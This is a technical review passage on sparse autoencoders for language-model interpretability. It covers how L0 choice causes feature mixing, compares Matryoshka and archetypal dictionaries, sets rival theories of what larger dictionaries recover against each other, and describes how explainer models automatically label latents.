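Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, and that a dictionary with too few active latents learns the wrong directions. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice between sparsity and accuracy.

A simple case shows why. Suppose an activation contains feature $\mathbf{d}_1$, and in 60% of such cases it also contains a perpendicular feature $\mathbf{d}_0$, both at strength 1. If only one latent may be active and it has the correct direction $\mathbf{d}_1$, it misses $\mathbf{d}_0$ whenever that is present, for an average squared error of 0.6. If its direction is $\mathbf{d}_1+0.6\,\mathbf{d}_0$ instead, the average error is

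$$0.6\times(1-0.6)^2+0.4\times0.6^2=0.24.$$

The wrong direction gives a much better reconstruction. Features that rarely occur together cause the opposite problem, because a latent for one can reduce the error by including a negative amount of the other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry could acquire a meaningless negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

One experiment used artificial data with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11, meaning that an average of 11 latents were active per input, learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. This mixed dictionary had a lower squared error than the correct dictionary under the same limit (2.73 compared with 4.88). Training provably moves away from the correct dictionary whenever L0 is too low, even if it starts there. Too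 high an L0 also produced mixtures but left many latents correct.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for an indirect sign of mixing in language models. Latents that contain pieces of the same features should have more similar directions. In the artificial data, the average similarity between pairs of latents was lowest at the correct L0. In dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Small sets of latents also best predicted the answers to over 100 classification tasks near that L0. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100, including those in Qwen-Scope that use 50 active latents.

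The figure of 200 is a rough guide, since for some layers the similarity hardly changed over a wide range of L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend it mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. A single L0 may not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to have become cleaner and others more mixed. Chanin and colleagues found the clearest first-letter latents at an L0 of only 25 to 100, and the best value varied by letter. Raising L0 can also reduce agreement between seeds, as it did for TopK dictionaries in Paulo and Belrose's experiments.

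### Matryoshka and archetypal autoencoders

The nested sizes of a Matryoshka dictionary discourage absorption. Suppose "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 latents and "short" comes later. The first 2,048 latents must represent the S in "short" on their own, so leaving the "starts with S" latent inactive would increase the loss.

Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents with five nested sizes on Gemma 2 2B. With an average of 40 active latents, they compared as follows with ordinary BatchTopK dictionaries:

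| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Training time | Baseline | About 50% longer |

Matryoshka dictionaries explain less variance, but the large reduction in absorption is well worth it. At higher L0, both types damaged Gemma's predictions by a similar amount. From about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, Matryoshka dictionaries improved or held steady on almost all the tests, while other types often got worse. These results suggest that splitting and absorption are avoidable in large dictionaries.

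Matryoshka training may not recover a unique set of features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the method doesn't guarantee the same latents across training runs or sparsity levels. In the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, Matryoshka training recovered fewer than a tenth of the true features.

Archetypal autoencoders are designed to reduce the disagreement between runs. They restrict each latent's direction to a weighted average of real activations, or close to one, which leaves training less freedom to settle on arbitrary directions. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) tested them on image models, pairing the latents from four runs and averaging their cosine similarities. The archetypal dictionaries agreed more than ordinary ones and reconstructed the activations about as well.

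*Ablating Archetypes* (2026) disputes the explanation for this agreement. The archetypal runs all started with the same decoder, so they could be similar because they began that way. A fair test would start the runs from different decoders and check whether they become more alike during training. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about an earlier study that matched latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, because the dictionaries it used all had the same seed.

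## Two theories of what a larger dictionary recovers

Peng and colleagues argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that a model may well have one fixed set of features, even though latents split, merge and vary with the random seed. They argue that larger dictionaries recover more of this set, starting with the most common features. In a rival theory, many features are curves or surfaces instead of single directions, and a larger dictionary may use its extra latents to cover the common ones more finely. Training a billion latents would find a great many new concepts under the first theory, but might find few under the second.

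### The atomic theory

The theory starts from a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis. Every activation is an exact sum of at most $K$ features out of a total of $M$, each with a positive strength:

$$\mathbf{x}=z_1\mathbf{a}_1+z_2\mathbf{a}_2+\dots+z_M\mathbf{a}_M.$$

Peng and colleagues call these features *atoms*. They also assume that different combinations of atoms produce clearly different activations. If $A$ is the matrix with the atoms' directions as its columns, then for every list $\mathbf{v}$ with at most $2K$ non-zero entries,

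$$\|A\mathbf{v}\|_2\ge\gamma\|\mathbf{v}\|_2,$$

where $\gamma$ is a fixed positive number. The difference between two descriptions with $K$ atoms each has at most $2K$ non-zero entries, so two different descriptions can never give the same activation.

The first theorem applies to any dictionary that meets the same condition as the atoms and reproduces every activation exactly. Such a dictionary needs at least $K$ active latents. If it has fewer than $M$ latents in total, at least $2K$ of them must sometimes be active at once. If it matches the atoms in both numbers, it must consist of the atoms themselves, perhaps in a different order.

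The theorem does not cover the coloured shapes from the discussion of meta-SAEs, where nine latents such as "blue square" describe each object with one active latent instead of two. It requires every set of $K$ atoms to occur together somewhere, with strengths that vary freely. No object in the example is both red and blue, and a single "blue square" latent works only if the colour and the shape always have strengths in the same proportion. Many concepts in real text also exclude each other, so the theorem describes an idealised case. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) defines atoms differently but also proves that sparse descriptions are unique under suitable conditions.

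### Which atoms a smaller dictionary recovers

Real dictionaries probably have far fewer latents than the model has atoms, and they reconstruct activations only approximately. The second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the *recovery principle*, covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is present, with the atoms sorted from most to least common. For a dictionary of $m$ latents, the total prevalence of the atoms beyond its size is

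$$T(m)=p_{m+1}+p_{m+2}+\dots+p_M.$$

The dictionary recovers atom $i$ if

$$p_i\ge C\,T(m),$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. Recovery means that some latent points in nearly the same direction as the atom and activates on nearly the same inputs. As $m$ grows, the tail $T(m)$ shrinks and rarer atoms pass the test.

The theorem no longer requires every combination of atoms to occur, but it has three other conditions. The autoencoder must allow $K$ active latents, where $K$ is the true number of atoms present. Its loss must be within a constant factor of the best possible. For any two atoms, each must also appear without the other some fixed share of the time, since no method could separate atoms that always occur together.

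The proof starts from the activations built from one set of $K$ atoms, which span $K$ dimensions. If the dictionary reconstructs these activations well, some set of $K$ latents must span almost the same $K$ dimensions. The different sets of atoms that contain atom $i$ span different subspaces, and the only direction common to all of them is that of atom $i$. The matching sets of latents must therefore share a single latent, which points in nearly the same direction. The argument fails if atom $i$ is so rare that the dictionary could reconstruct most of its combinations badly with little effect on the loss, so the theorem compares $p_i$ with the tail.

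A third theorem extends this to hierarchies, where a child atom such as "dog" never appears without its parent, "pet". The directions are then ambiguous, because for any number $\lambda$

$$z_p\mathbf{a}_p+z_c\mathbf{a}_c=(z_p+\lambda z_c)\,\mathbf{a}_p+z_c\,(\mathbf{a}_c-\lambda\mathbf{a}_p).$$

As long as $\lambda$ is not negative, the parent and child latents activate on the same inputs in either version. The theorem therefore guarantees the right activation patterns but not the right directions.

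Absorption corresponds to $\lambda=-1$, where the child's direction includes the parent's and the parent's strength drops to $z_p-z_c$. Peng and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the child is sometimes stronger than the parent, which would make $z_p-z_c$ negative. In the earlier example with "short", both strengths were always 1, so the parent's strength could fall to zero. The theorem therefore rules out absorption by relying on an assumption about strengths that may not hold in a language model.

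### Three tests on embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and NVIDIA's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. Embedding models turn a whole text into a single vector for uses such as search. They trained TopK dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on about 90 million embeddings per model. They raised $k$ with dictionary size, from 32 in the four smallest to 128 in the two largest.

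The first prediction is that many latents in a small dictionary have counterparts in every larger one. Peng and colleagues paired latents one to one and required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For the Gemini model, they also counted how many latents had a match in a second dictionary of the same size trained from a different seed:

| Latents | Matched in every larger dictionary, Gemini | The same, Nemotron | Matched under another seed, Gemini |
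|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

The figure of about 70% that Peng and colleagues emphasise is the highest among these three sizes. The share is lower at 32,768 latents, even with only two larger dictionaries to match. But a latent from a Gemini dictionary of that size was almost as likely to reappear in both larger dictionaries as in a second run at the same size, so changing the size reduced reappearance little more than changing the seed did. At the larger sizes, common latents were much more likely than rare ones to persist, as the theory predicts.

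The second prediction is that dictionaries trained on different text share the atoms common in both. Peng and colleagues compared dictionaries of 16,384 latents trained on all the text, on the datasets built from Wikipedia, on the datasets without Wikipedia, and on two random groups of datasets. Between 26% and 59% of the latents matched, depending on the pair. Their baseline was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. At most 15% of the PCA directions matched, with a median of 1%. Some pairs shared training text, so the upper end of the latents' range may overstate how well they carry over to new text.

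The third prediction is that large enough dictionaries recover parents and children together. Peng and colleagues tested this on three hierarchies: the first one or two letters of 200,000 words, the countries and continents of 69,182 cities, and the biological classification of 123,495 species. For each category, they chose the best single latent on part of the data and scored it on the rest. At every level of every hierarchy, the average score was highest for dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

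No dictionary reliably detected a city's continent from its name alone, so the researchers embedded the question "what continent is [city] in" instead. They also searched the largest Gemini dictionary for hierarchies without supplying categories, by looking for latents that usually activate alongside a broader one. This produced 114,762 parent–child pairs, some of which form a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns.

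### A parent latent that disappears and returns

For some categories, recovery of the parent followed a U shape, falling as the dictionary grew and then rising again. The Gemini latent for words starting with "a" is an example. The table shows the share of words with each two-letter beginning on which it activated:

| Latents | $k$ | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
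| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues explain the pattern by the number of latents a dictionary has available for a group of related atoms. Suppose the atoms are "pet", "dog" and "cat". With only one latent, the best direction mixes all three, and the latent activates on every pet. With two latents, the best choice is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat". These reconstruct every text perfectly, but neither activates on pets in general. With three, each atom can have its own latent, so one latent again activates on every pet. Peng and colleagues call the mixed latents *molecules*. In the 2,048-latent dictionary, the latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" all contained a substantial amount of the "a" direction, as this account predicts.

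The two-latent solution also uses only one active latent per text, while the atoms need two. A tight limit on active latents can therefore produce splitting even when the dictionary has room for every atom. In the experiment, $k$ rose with dictionary size, and the U shape disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries the same $k$ as the largest. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from too strict a limit on active latents. This makes the U shape weak evidence that adding latents alone recovers lost parents.

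The kind of sparsity rule matters as well as its strictness. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) proves that in an optimal dictionary trained with an L1 penalty and an ideal encoder, no latent activates only while another is active. A "dog" latent that activates only alongside a "pet" latent breaks this condition, because tilting the "dog" direction towards "pet" would lower the total activation strength. A parent category and its child therefore can't both keep their own latents, however large the dictionary is. With unlimited latents, such a dictionary would refine its categories until every distinct direction in the data had its own latent.

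This conclusion doesn't apply to the recovery principle, because it limits only the number of active latents and doesn't penalize their strengths. Templeton and colleagues, however, trained the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries with an L1 penalty, which does penalize strength, and the San Francisco latent split into eleven. Peng and colleagues attribute the split to too high a penalty, but Dorrell's result implies that even a low penalty would cause some splitting.

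### How far the guarantee reaches

The recovery principle guarantees much less than the experiments found. Suppose the atom of rank $r$ has a frequency proportional to $1/r^a$, with $a>1$. Then the number of atoms that the theorem guarantees grows at least as fast as $m^{1-1/a}$, where $m$ is the dictionary size. For $a=2$ this is $\sqrt{m}$, so 100 times as many latents would guarantee only 10 times as many atoms.

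At $a=1$, the exact Zipf's law, the guarantee can be empty. With a billion atoms and 12 million latents, the prevalence of the most common atom relative to the tail is

$$\frac{p_1}{T(m)}=\frac{1}{\sum_{r=12{,}000{,}001}^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}1/r}\approx\frac{1}{4.42}\approx0.23.$$

Since $C$ is greater than 1, the theorem doesn't guarantee recovery of even this atom. The 12 million most common atoms would account for 79% of all occurrences, but the remaining 21% is more than four times the prevalence of any single atom.

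The constant $C$ is also enormous. The choices Peng and colleagues make in their proof imply that it is at least $32K(8K)^{K-1}$, which exceeds $10^{77}$ for $K=32$. No practical dictionary has a tail small enough to meet this condition. The theorem shows that recovery must eventually happen under its assumptions, but it gives no useful estimate of the dictionary size required.

Peng and colleagues say the bound is weak, and their simulations support this. They created 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions, with eight present at a time, and varied the exponent from 0.8 to 2.4. TopK autoencoders recovered a much larger share of the atoms than the theorem guarantees. With an exponent of 1.6 and the correct $k$, about 95% of the latents had a counterpart with a similar activation pattern in every larger dictionary.

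Autoencoders did worse on harder artificial data. In the test by Korznikov and colleagues, even the best autoencoder explained most of the variance but recovered fewer than half of the features, so a fairly good reconstruction doesn't ensure recovery. The theorem requires a loss close to the best possible, and nobody knows what the best possible loss is for a real language model.

It is also unclear whether the experimental results carry over from embedding models to the residual stream. An embedding summarises a whole text, while the residual stream has a separate activation for each token and carries the information the model uses to predict the next one. Peng and colleagues call residual streams the natural next test.

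Existing results from language models are less favourable to the atomic theory. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in larger Gemma dictionaries, and Bussmann and colleagues found that larger dictionaries often did worse on their tests when trained without the Matryoshka method. Defenders of the atomic theory can attribute both results to a dictionary that is still too small or a $k$ that is too low. Unless researchers find an independent way to determine the right $k$, the theory will be hard to refute.

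### Curved features and the allocation of latents

The rival theory drops the assumption that every feature is a direction. A *feature manifold* is a feature whose values lie along a curve or surface in activation space, such as the circle of weekdays. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found such shapes for ages, temperatures, years and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. Moving activations along a curve, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, changed the model's output probabilities smoothly, so these shapes affect what the model does.

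Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a problem of dividing $N$ latents among features. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs that contain feature $i$, $n_i$ the number of latents devoted to it, and $L_i(n_i)$ the loss that remains on it. Training then minimises

$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i)\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_i n_i=N.$$

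This assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular parts of the space. Absorption and superposition both violate these assumptions, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge.

The best allocation gives each additional latent to the feature where it lowers the sum most. If a feature is a single direction, its first latent removes nearly all the error and a second is useless. A dictionary of $N$ latents then learns the $N$ most common features, which is a stronger version of what the atomic theory predicts.

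A curve can absorb many more latents. In one experiment, Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on points around a circle. Each extra latent let the others cover a shorter arc, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of them. This is called *tiling*. Suppose the loss on a manifold falls as $n^{-\beta}$. An additional latent then lowers the total loss by about

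$$p\,\beta\,n^{-(1+\beta)},$$

and the dictionary keeps adding latents to the manifold as long as this exceeds the benefit of learning a new, rarer feature.

If every feature is a manifold of this kind and frequencies are proportional to $1/r^a$, the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$ when $\beta$ is larger than $a-1$. When $\beta$ is smaller, the number grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/a}$, so a shrinking share of the latents goes to new features. This harmful regime occurs when tiling keeps lowering the loss for a long time and the remaining features are so rare that learning one barely lowers it.

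A single common manifold is enough to cause the problem. The following figures come from applying the allocation rule with $a=1.5$ and $\beta=0.05$, where the most common feature is a manifold and all the others are single directions:

| Latents | Features found | Share of latents tiling the manifold |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,500 | 65% |
| 1 million | 110,000 | 89% |
| 100 million | 2.9 million | 97% |

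The last row agrees with the simulation by Michaud and colleagues, in which 100 million latents recovered 3 million features. Both the harmful regime and the atomic theory's power-law guarantee require $a > 1$, so a steep fall in frequencies wouldn't favour either theory.

### Are real dictionaries in the harmful regime?

Michaud and colleagues leave this question open because nobody knows the true values of $a$ and $\beta$. To estimate $a$, they sorted the latents of two public Gemma 2 dictionaries by how often they activate. Between the 100th and the 10,000th latent, the frequencies fell with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74. They interpret these exponents as estimates of $a-1$, which would put $a$ at roughly 1.5 to 1.7. This looks like a mistake, since the exponents describe the frequencies themselves and so correspond to $a$. Values of $a$ below 1 would rule out both the harmful regime and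 the atomic theory's power-law guarantee. In either case, latent frequencies are unreliable estimates of feature frequencies, because absorption and tiling change how often latents activate.

The evidence on $\beta$ is more informative. For points on the surface of a sphere in six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, with a $\beta$ of about 0.05. But all these points were at the same distance from the centre, as if the feature were always present at the same strength. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance vary, extra latents stopped helping after about $2d$ for a manifold in $d$ dimensions, which is enough for one latent in each direction along each axis. Features in real models vary in strength, so Michaud and colleagues consider this the strongest argument against the harmful regime.

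A study of a production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, supports the same view. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how the model decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The model tracks the number of characters since the last line break. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisted curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variation.

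In a dictionary of 10 million latents, Gurnee and colleagues found only ten that tile this curve. One activates between about 35 and 55 characters, another between about 45 and 65, and the ranges widen as the count rises. Ten is close to the 12 that the $2d$ rule would give for six dimensions. They report finding these latents in dictionaries of other sizes too, although some split by line width. Runaway tiling evidently didn't happen here, though this is only one manifold.

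Bhalla and colleagues found more waste in smaller dictionaries. They trained five types of autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B, with 8 or 16 latents per dimension, and selected the latents that best reconstructed each manifold. Reconstruction kept improving as they added latents well beyond the number that the manifold's dimensions would require. Among the latents for calendar years, some activated on years with the same final digit, while others tracked the decade. They call it *dilution* when many overlapping latents represent a manifold that a small fixed group could cover. The result shows that manifolds use up extra latents, but not that their share of the latents grows with the dictionary.

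Extreme tiling should also be visible in the latents' directions, because if thousands of latents share a few dimensions, some must point almost the same way. Michaud and colleagues found few such pairs in Gemma 2 2B. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one dictionary they examined, those neighbours were dead. They found many more close pairs in an image-recognition model, though these could be duplicates.

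This check can miss milder tiling. Bhalla and colleagues point out that latents covering different parts of a manifold need not have similar directions. When they compared latents for colours, weekdays and temperatures, they couldn't tell from the directions which latents belonged together. Statistics on which latents activate together separated the three groups much better.

### A measurement that would separate the theories

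Manifolds alone don't refute the atomic theory. Peng and colleagues represented the 366 dates of the year using only the activation strengths of twelve month-related latents from their largest Gemini dictionary, and the dates still formed a circular pattern. Eight colour latents likewise reproduced the arrangement of several hundred colours. A circle can therefore arise from a fixed set of atoms with overlapping activations.

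The persistence test can't show which theory is right either, because a tiled circle would pass it. If a larger dictionary places eight latents evenly around a circle, every direction on the circle is within 22.5 degrees of one of them, a cosine similarity of at least 0.92. Four evenly spaced latents from a smaller dictionary would therefore all have matches above the 0.7 threshold, even if the larger dictionary had only divided the same circle more finely.

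A better test would count the latents on each manifold as the dictionary grows. Researchers could choose known manifolds, such as dates or character counts, and rare concepts that are not part of any continuum, such as London boroughs. They would then train dictionaries of increasing size on the same residual stream, using several seeds and comparing sizes at the same $k$, because the seed and $k$ both affect which latents appear. They would find the latents on each manifold by recording when latents activate instead of comparing their directions.

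If the atomic theory is right, the number of latents per manifold should level off, the latents for the twelve months should each keep covering the same range of dates, and most new latents should go to concepts that had none. In the harmful regime, manifolds should take a growing share of the latents, with each latent covering a narrower range, while coverage of rare concepts falls further behind dictionary size. Finer calendar latents alone wouldn't settle which theory is right, because 25 December could well be an atom of its own. Researchers also need to count the rare concepts the dictionary covers to tell whether tiling is displacing any.

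Gurnee and colleagues' comparison across dictionary sizes comes closest to this measurement, but it follows a single manifold and doesn't count rare concepts. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published the full measurement for a language model.

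## How a language model labels a latent

A dictionary is of little use until its latents have labels, and people can't read examples for millions of latents. Researchers therefore use a language model, called the *explainer*, to label them. It reads text in which a latent is active and writes a short description of what the examples have in common.

### From neurons to latents

Current methods descend from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. Bills and colleagues ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and recorded each neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the five excerpts where its activation peaked highest, with one token and its activation per line. GPT-4 then wrote a short description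 of what the neuron responds to.

Most of these labels predicted the neurons' activity poorly, partly because no short label fits a polysemantic neuron. In its announcement of the work, OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had a label that scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Researchers now mostly label latents instead of neurons.

The prompt has changed as well. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, pointed out that the list format takes four times as many tokens as the text and is hard to follow. They instead gave the explainer the text in its normal form, with brackets around the most active tokens or a list of them underneath. The shortest versions cut the prompt from 2,338 tokens to under 1,000 and produced better labels when GPT-3.5 was the explainer, but made no significant difference with GPT-4.

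### One latent, step by step

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a pipeline from the research group EleutherAI that many later projects have used or adapted. One of their examples is latent 209 in a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for layer 8 of Google's Gemma 2 9B. It received its label as follows:

1. The researchers ran 10 million tokens of general text through Gemma, in about 39,000 passages of 256 tokens, and recorded where each latent was active and how strongly. A single run provides the data for every latent in the dictionary.
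2. They chose 40 excerpts in which latent 209 was active, each 32 tokens long. The active token could be anywhere in the excerpt.
3. They put double angle brackets around the active tokens and listed the strength of each one after the excerpt.
4. They gave the excerpts to the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, with instructions to find the common pattern, ignore uninformative examples and describe the pattern concisely. The prompt also contained worked examples. In one of these, the brackets enclose phrases such as "over the moon", and the correct answer is that the latent responds to common idioms in positive text.
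5. They kept the last line of the explainer's answer as the label.

According to the resulting label, latent 209 responds to words about separation, such as buffers, zones and cushions, or to informal words such as "buff" and "Buffy". The explainer produced this label from 1,280 tokens of text, without information about the latent's direction or its effect on Gemma's output.

The explainer also had no examples of text that leaves the latent inactive, which makes some mistakes hard to avoid. In a 2024 blog post on an earlier version of the pipeline, EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". An explainer that receives only activating text could easily choose the broader label "the word stop". A sentence about a bus stop that leaves the latent inactive would rule that label out.

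EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability* documents Delphi, the current version of the software. Delphi can search for text that resembles the activating excerpts but doesn't activate the latent, and include up to five of these counterexamples in the prompt. The default settings still use 10 million tokens and Llama 3.1 70B. *Automating interpretability with agents* calls Delphi the current standard for labelling latents.

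Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a similar method that uses ten activating phrases and ten randomly chosen non-activating ones. For most of their work, they reused 61,521 existing labels for a Goodfire dictionary of 65,536 latents. But when they compared the behaviour of different language models, they relabelled the 200 latents that differed most, to reduce the effect of bad labels.

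Making the explainer reason step by step before it answers seems to help little. Paulo and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 70B and found no significant improvement, though it used much more compute. In EleutherAI's earlier tests, the extra reasoning led the explainer to focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer labels.

### Strong examples or typical ones

The label depends heavily on which excerpts the explainer receives. Paulo and colleagues labelled latent 209 twice, once from its strongest activations and once from a random sample of all its activations. They did the same for a latent in layer 32 that responds to food. The labels in the table are shortened. Accuracy is the share of excerpts for which another language model, given only the label, correctly judged whether the latent was active.

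| Latent | Examples | Label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 209, layer 8 | Strongest | A buffer that separates or protects things, in physical, chemical or digital settings | 74% |
| 209, layer 8 | Random | Words for separation (buffers, zones, cushions), or "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy" | 93% |
| 293, layer 32 | Strongest | Food, or events with food, often mentioning leftovers | 89% |
| 293, layer 32 | Random | Tokens near prepositions, articles, and words for possession or quantity | 54% |

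For latent 209, the label based on the strongest examples was too narrow. Almost all of those examples contain "buffer", while the random ones also include buffets, the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon and a council that "rebuffs" calls. The label based on the random examples was better, but it still missed the simplest pattern, the letters "buff", which most of those examples share.

The label based on random examples of the food latent was so vague that it was barely better than guessing. A latent's weak activations often have little to do with its main meaning, as with the Arabic script latent, so a random sample can contain many examples that obscure the pattern.

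The strongest examples are also a tiny fraction of a common latent's activations. A latent that is active on one token in 1,000 has about 10,000 activations in the sample, and the top 40 are 0.4% of them.

Across more than 500 latents, randomly sampled examples produced more accurate labels on average than the strongest examples alone. Taking equal numbers of examples from each tenth of the activation range worked about as well as random sampling. Labels based on the strongest examples were better at excluding text that didn't activate the latent, but worse at recognising text that activated it weakly.

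Bills and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion. According to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), their labels scored best when GPT-4 received only the top five excerpts, and adding weaker activations lowered the scores. The results may differ partly because Bills and colleagues labelled neurons, whose weaker activations often involve unrelated concepts, and partly because the tests differed. Atkinson and Feucht explain in *Automated Interpretability* (2024) that Bills and colleagues scored many labels on a mixture of top excerpts and random text, because random text alone rarely activates a neuron, whereas Paulo and colleagues drew their activating test examples evenly from the whole range of activation strengths.

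Each test thus favoured labels written from the kind of examples it contained, so neither shows which kind of label is better in general. A label based on strong activations may be preferable for understanding what a latent mainly represents, but someone who needs to predict every activation, for example to use the latent as a detector, needs a label that covers the weaker ones too.

### Latents that the pipeline handles badly

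The pipeline needs examples, and rarely active latents may have none. In the Gemma dictionary of 131,000 latents, an average of 30% of latents per layer were active 200 times or fewer in the 10 million tokens, and 15% were never active. In a dictionary of 16,000 latents for the same model, only about 10% were active 200 times or fewer.

Many of these latents work normally on other text. When Paulo and colleagues used a collection of text closer to the dictionary's training data, the share that was never active fell from 15% to 1%. When they kept the original collection but used passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, the share fell to 5%.

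Larger dictionaries need larger samples because they include latents for rarer concepts. A latent has to be active on about one token in 250,000 to provide 40 activations in 10 million tokens. The rarest concepts with an even chance of having a latent in the 34M Claude dictionary occur about once in 12 million tokens, so finding 40 examples would take about 480 million tokens. For a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, it would take 40 billion.

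Latents that depend on long context are also difficult to label. If a latent is active on a character's name only when the character died several paragraphs earlier, an excerpt of 32 tokens won't contain the reason. Longer excerpts would require either fewer examples or a more capable explainer, and Paulo and colleagues left this problem for later work. Short excerpts also don't show where a token falls in the passage. EleutherAI found latents in GPT-2 that respond to position, but they made up less than 0.1% of the latents in any layer.

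Other latents are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by the text that activates them. One latent in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words about reputation, but Paulo and colleagues found no simple description of the text that activates it. It activates where a word about reputation is likely to come next, and describing all such places would mean describing much of how Gemma predicts such a word.

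EleutherAI gives a similar example of a latent from Pythia, a small open model. The latent was active on assorted function words and punctuation, and the explainer found no pattern in them. The tokens that the latent made more likely included "her", "she" and "herself". When the prompt listed these tokens, the explainer correctly identified a focus on female pronouns.

### Labels based on the output

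*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways to find the tokens that a latent promotes. Both rely on the model's last step, which multiplies the final residual stream by a matrix $W_U$ to give every token in the vocabulary a score. A token with a higher score is more likely to come next.

The simpler method, VocabProj, applies this step directly to the latent's decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$:

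$$\mathbf{w}=W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{d}_i),$$

where LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies before the multiplication. The largest entries of $\mathbf{w}$ belong to the tokens that the latent promotes most, and the smallest to those it suppresses most. The explainer receives the top 50 and the bottom 50 and writes a label from them. This takes one matrix multiplication and no text, but it ignores everything that later layers do with the latent's direction. The resulting labels were worse at describing the effects of latents in early layers.

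TokenChange includes the effect of the later layers. It runs the model on 32 short random prompts, first normally and then with the latent held at a high strength, and records the average change in each token's score. The explainer then receives the 20 tokens at each end of the list ranked by this change.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplified latents in several models and had a judge model use only the label to pick the resulting text from three options. For the residual-stream dictionaries of Gemma 2 2B, the judge was right 49% of the time with ordinary labels, 55% with TokenChange and 57% with VocabProj, compared with 33% for guessing. Ordinary labels better described which text activates a latent. Combining the two kinds of information improved on the best single method by 6–10 percentage points on both tasks.

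A latent's two labels can both be accurate and still be quite different. One latent is active mainly on text about business and financial competition, and amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, these facts suggest that the latent promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Among 100 latents with good labels of both kinds, the two labels were similar for 41. For 23 they described different aspects that made sense together, for another 23 the output label was more general, and for the remaining 13 there was no clear connection. Disagreement is probably more common among latents in general, because this sample excluded any whose labels failed either test.

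Output labels can also help researchers find text that activates supposedly dead latents. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts for 1,850 Gemma 2 2B latents with no recorded activations, using the tokens each latent promotes or suppresses. The prompts activated 62% of the latents from the residual stream and 9% of those from the feed-forward layers. Most successful prompts contained only a start marker and one other token. This is very unlike ordinary text, so the result doesn't show that these latents respond to a recognisable concept in normal use.

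Public labels now draw on output information too. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring dictionaries, offers search over 50 million latents and other directions. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes a prompt for the site that lists the tokens a latent promotes and the tokens that directly follow its strongest activations. For one latent, the older prompt had produced a mixture of locations, political words and code, while the new one produced the label "cities". For another, the old label was "citation numbers", even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as explainer. The token after each of that latent's strongest activations was always 8, so the new label was "say 8". The promoted tokens would not have revealed this because they were unrelated to the number.

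Lin acknowledges that the new prompt may miss subtle patterns in longer text because it relies heavily on lists of single tokens. Output labels also work poorly for latents whose role is hard to express in words from the vocabulary, such as those that track position.

### Reading the weights directly

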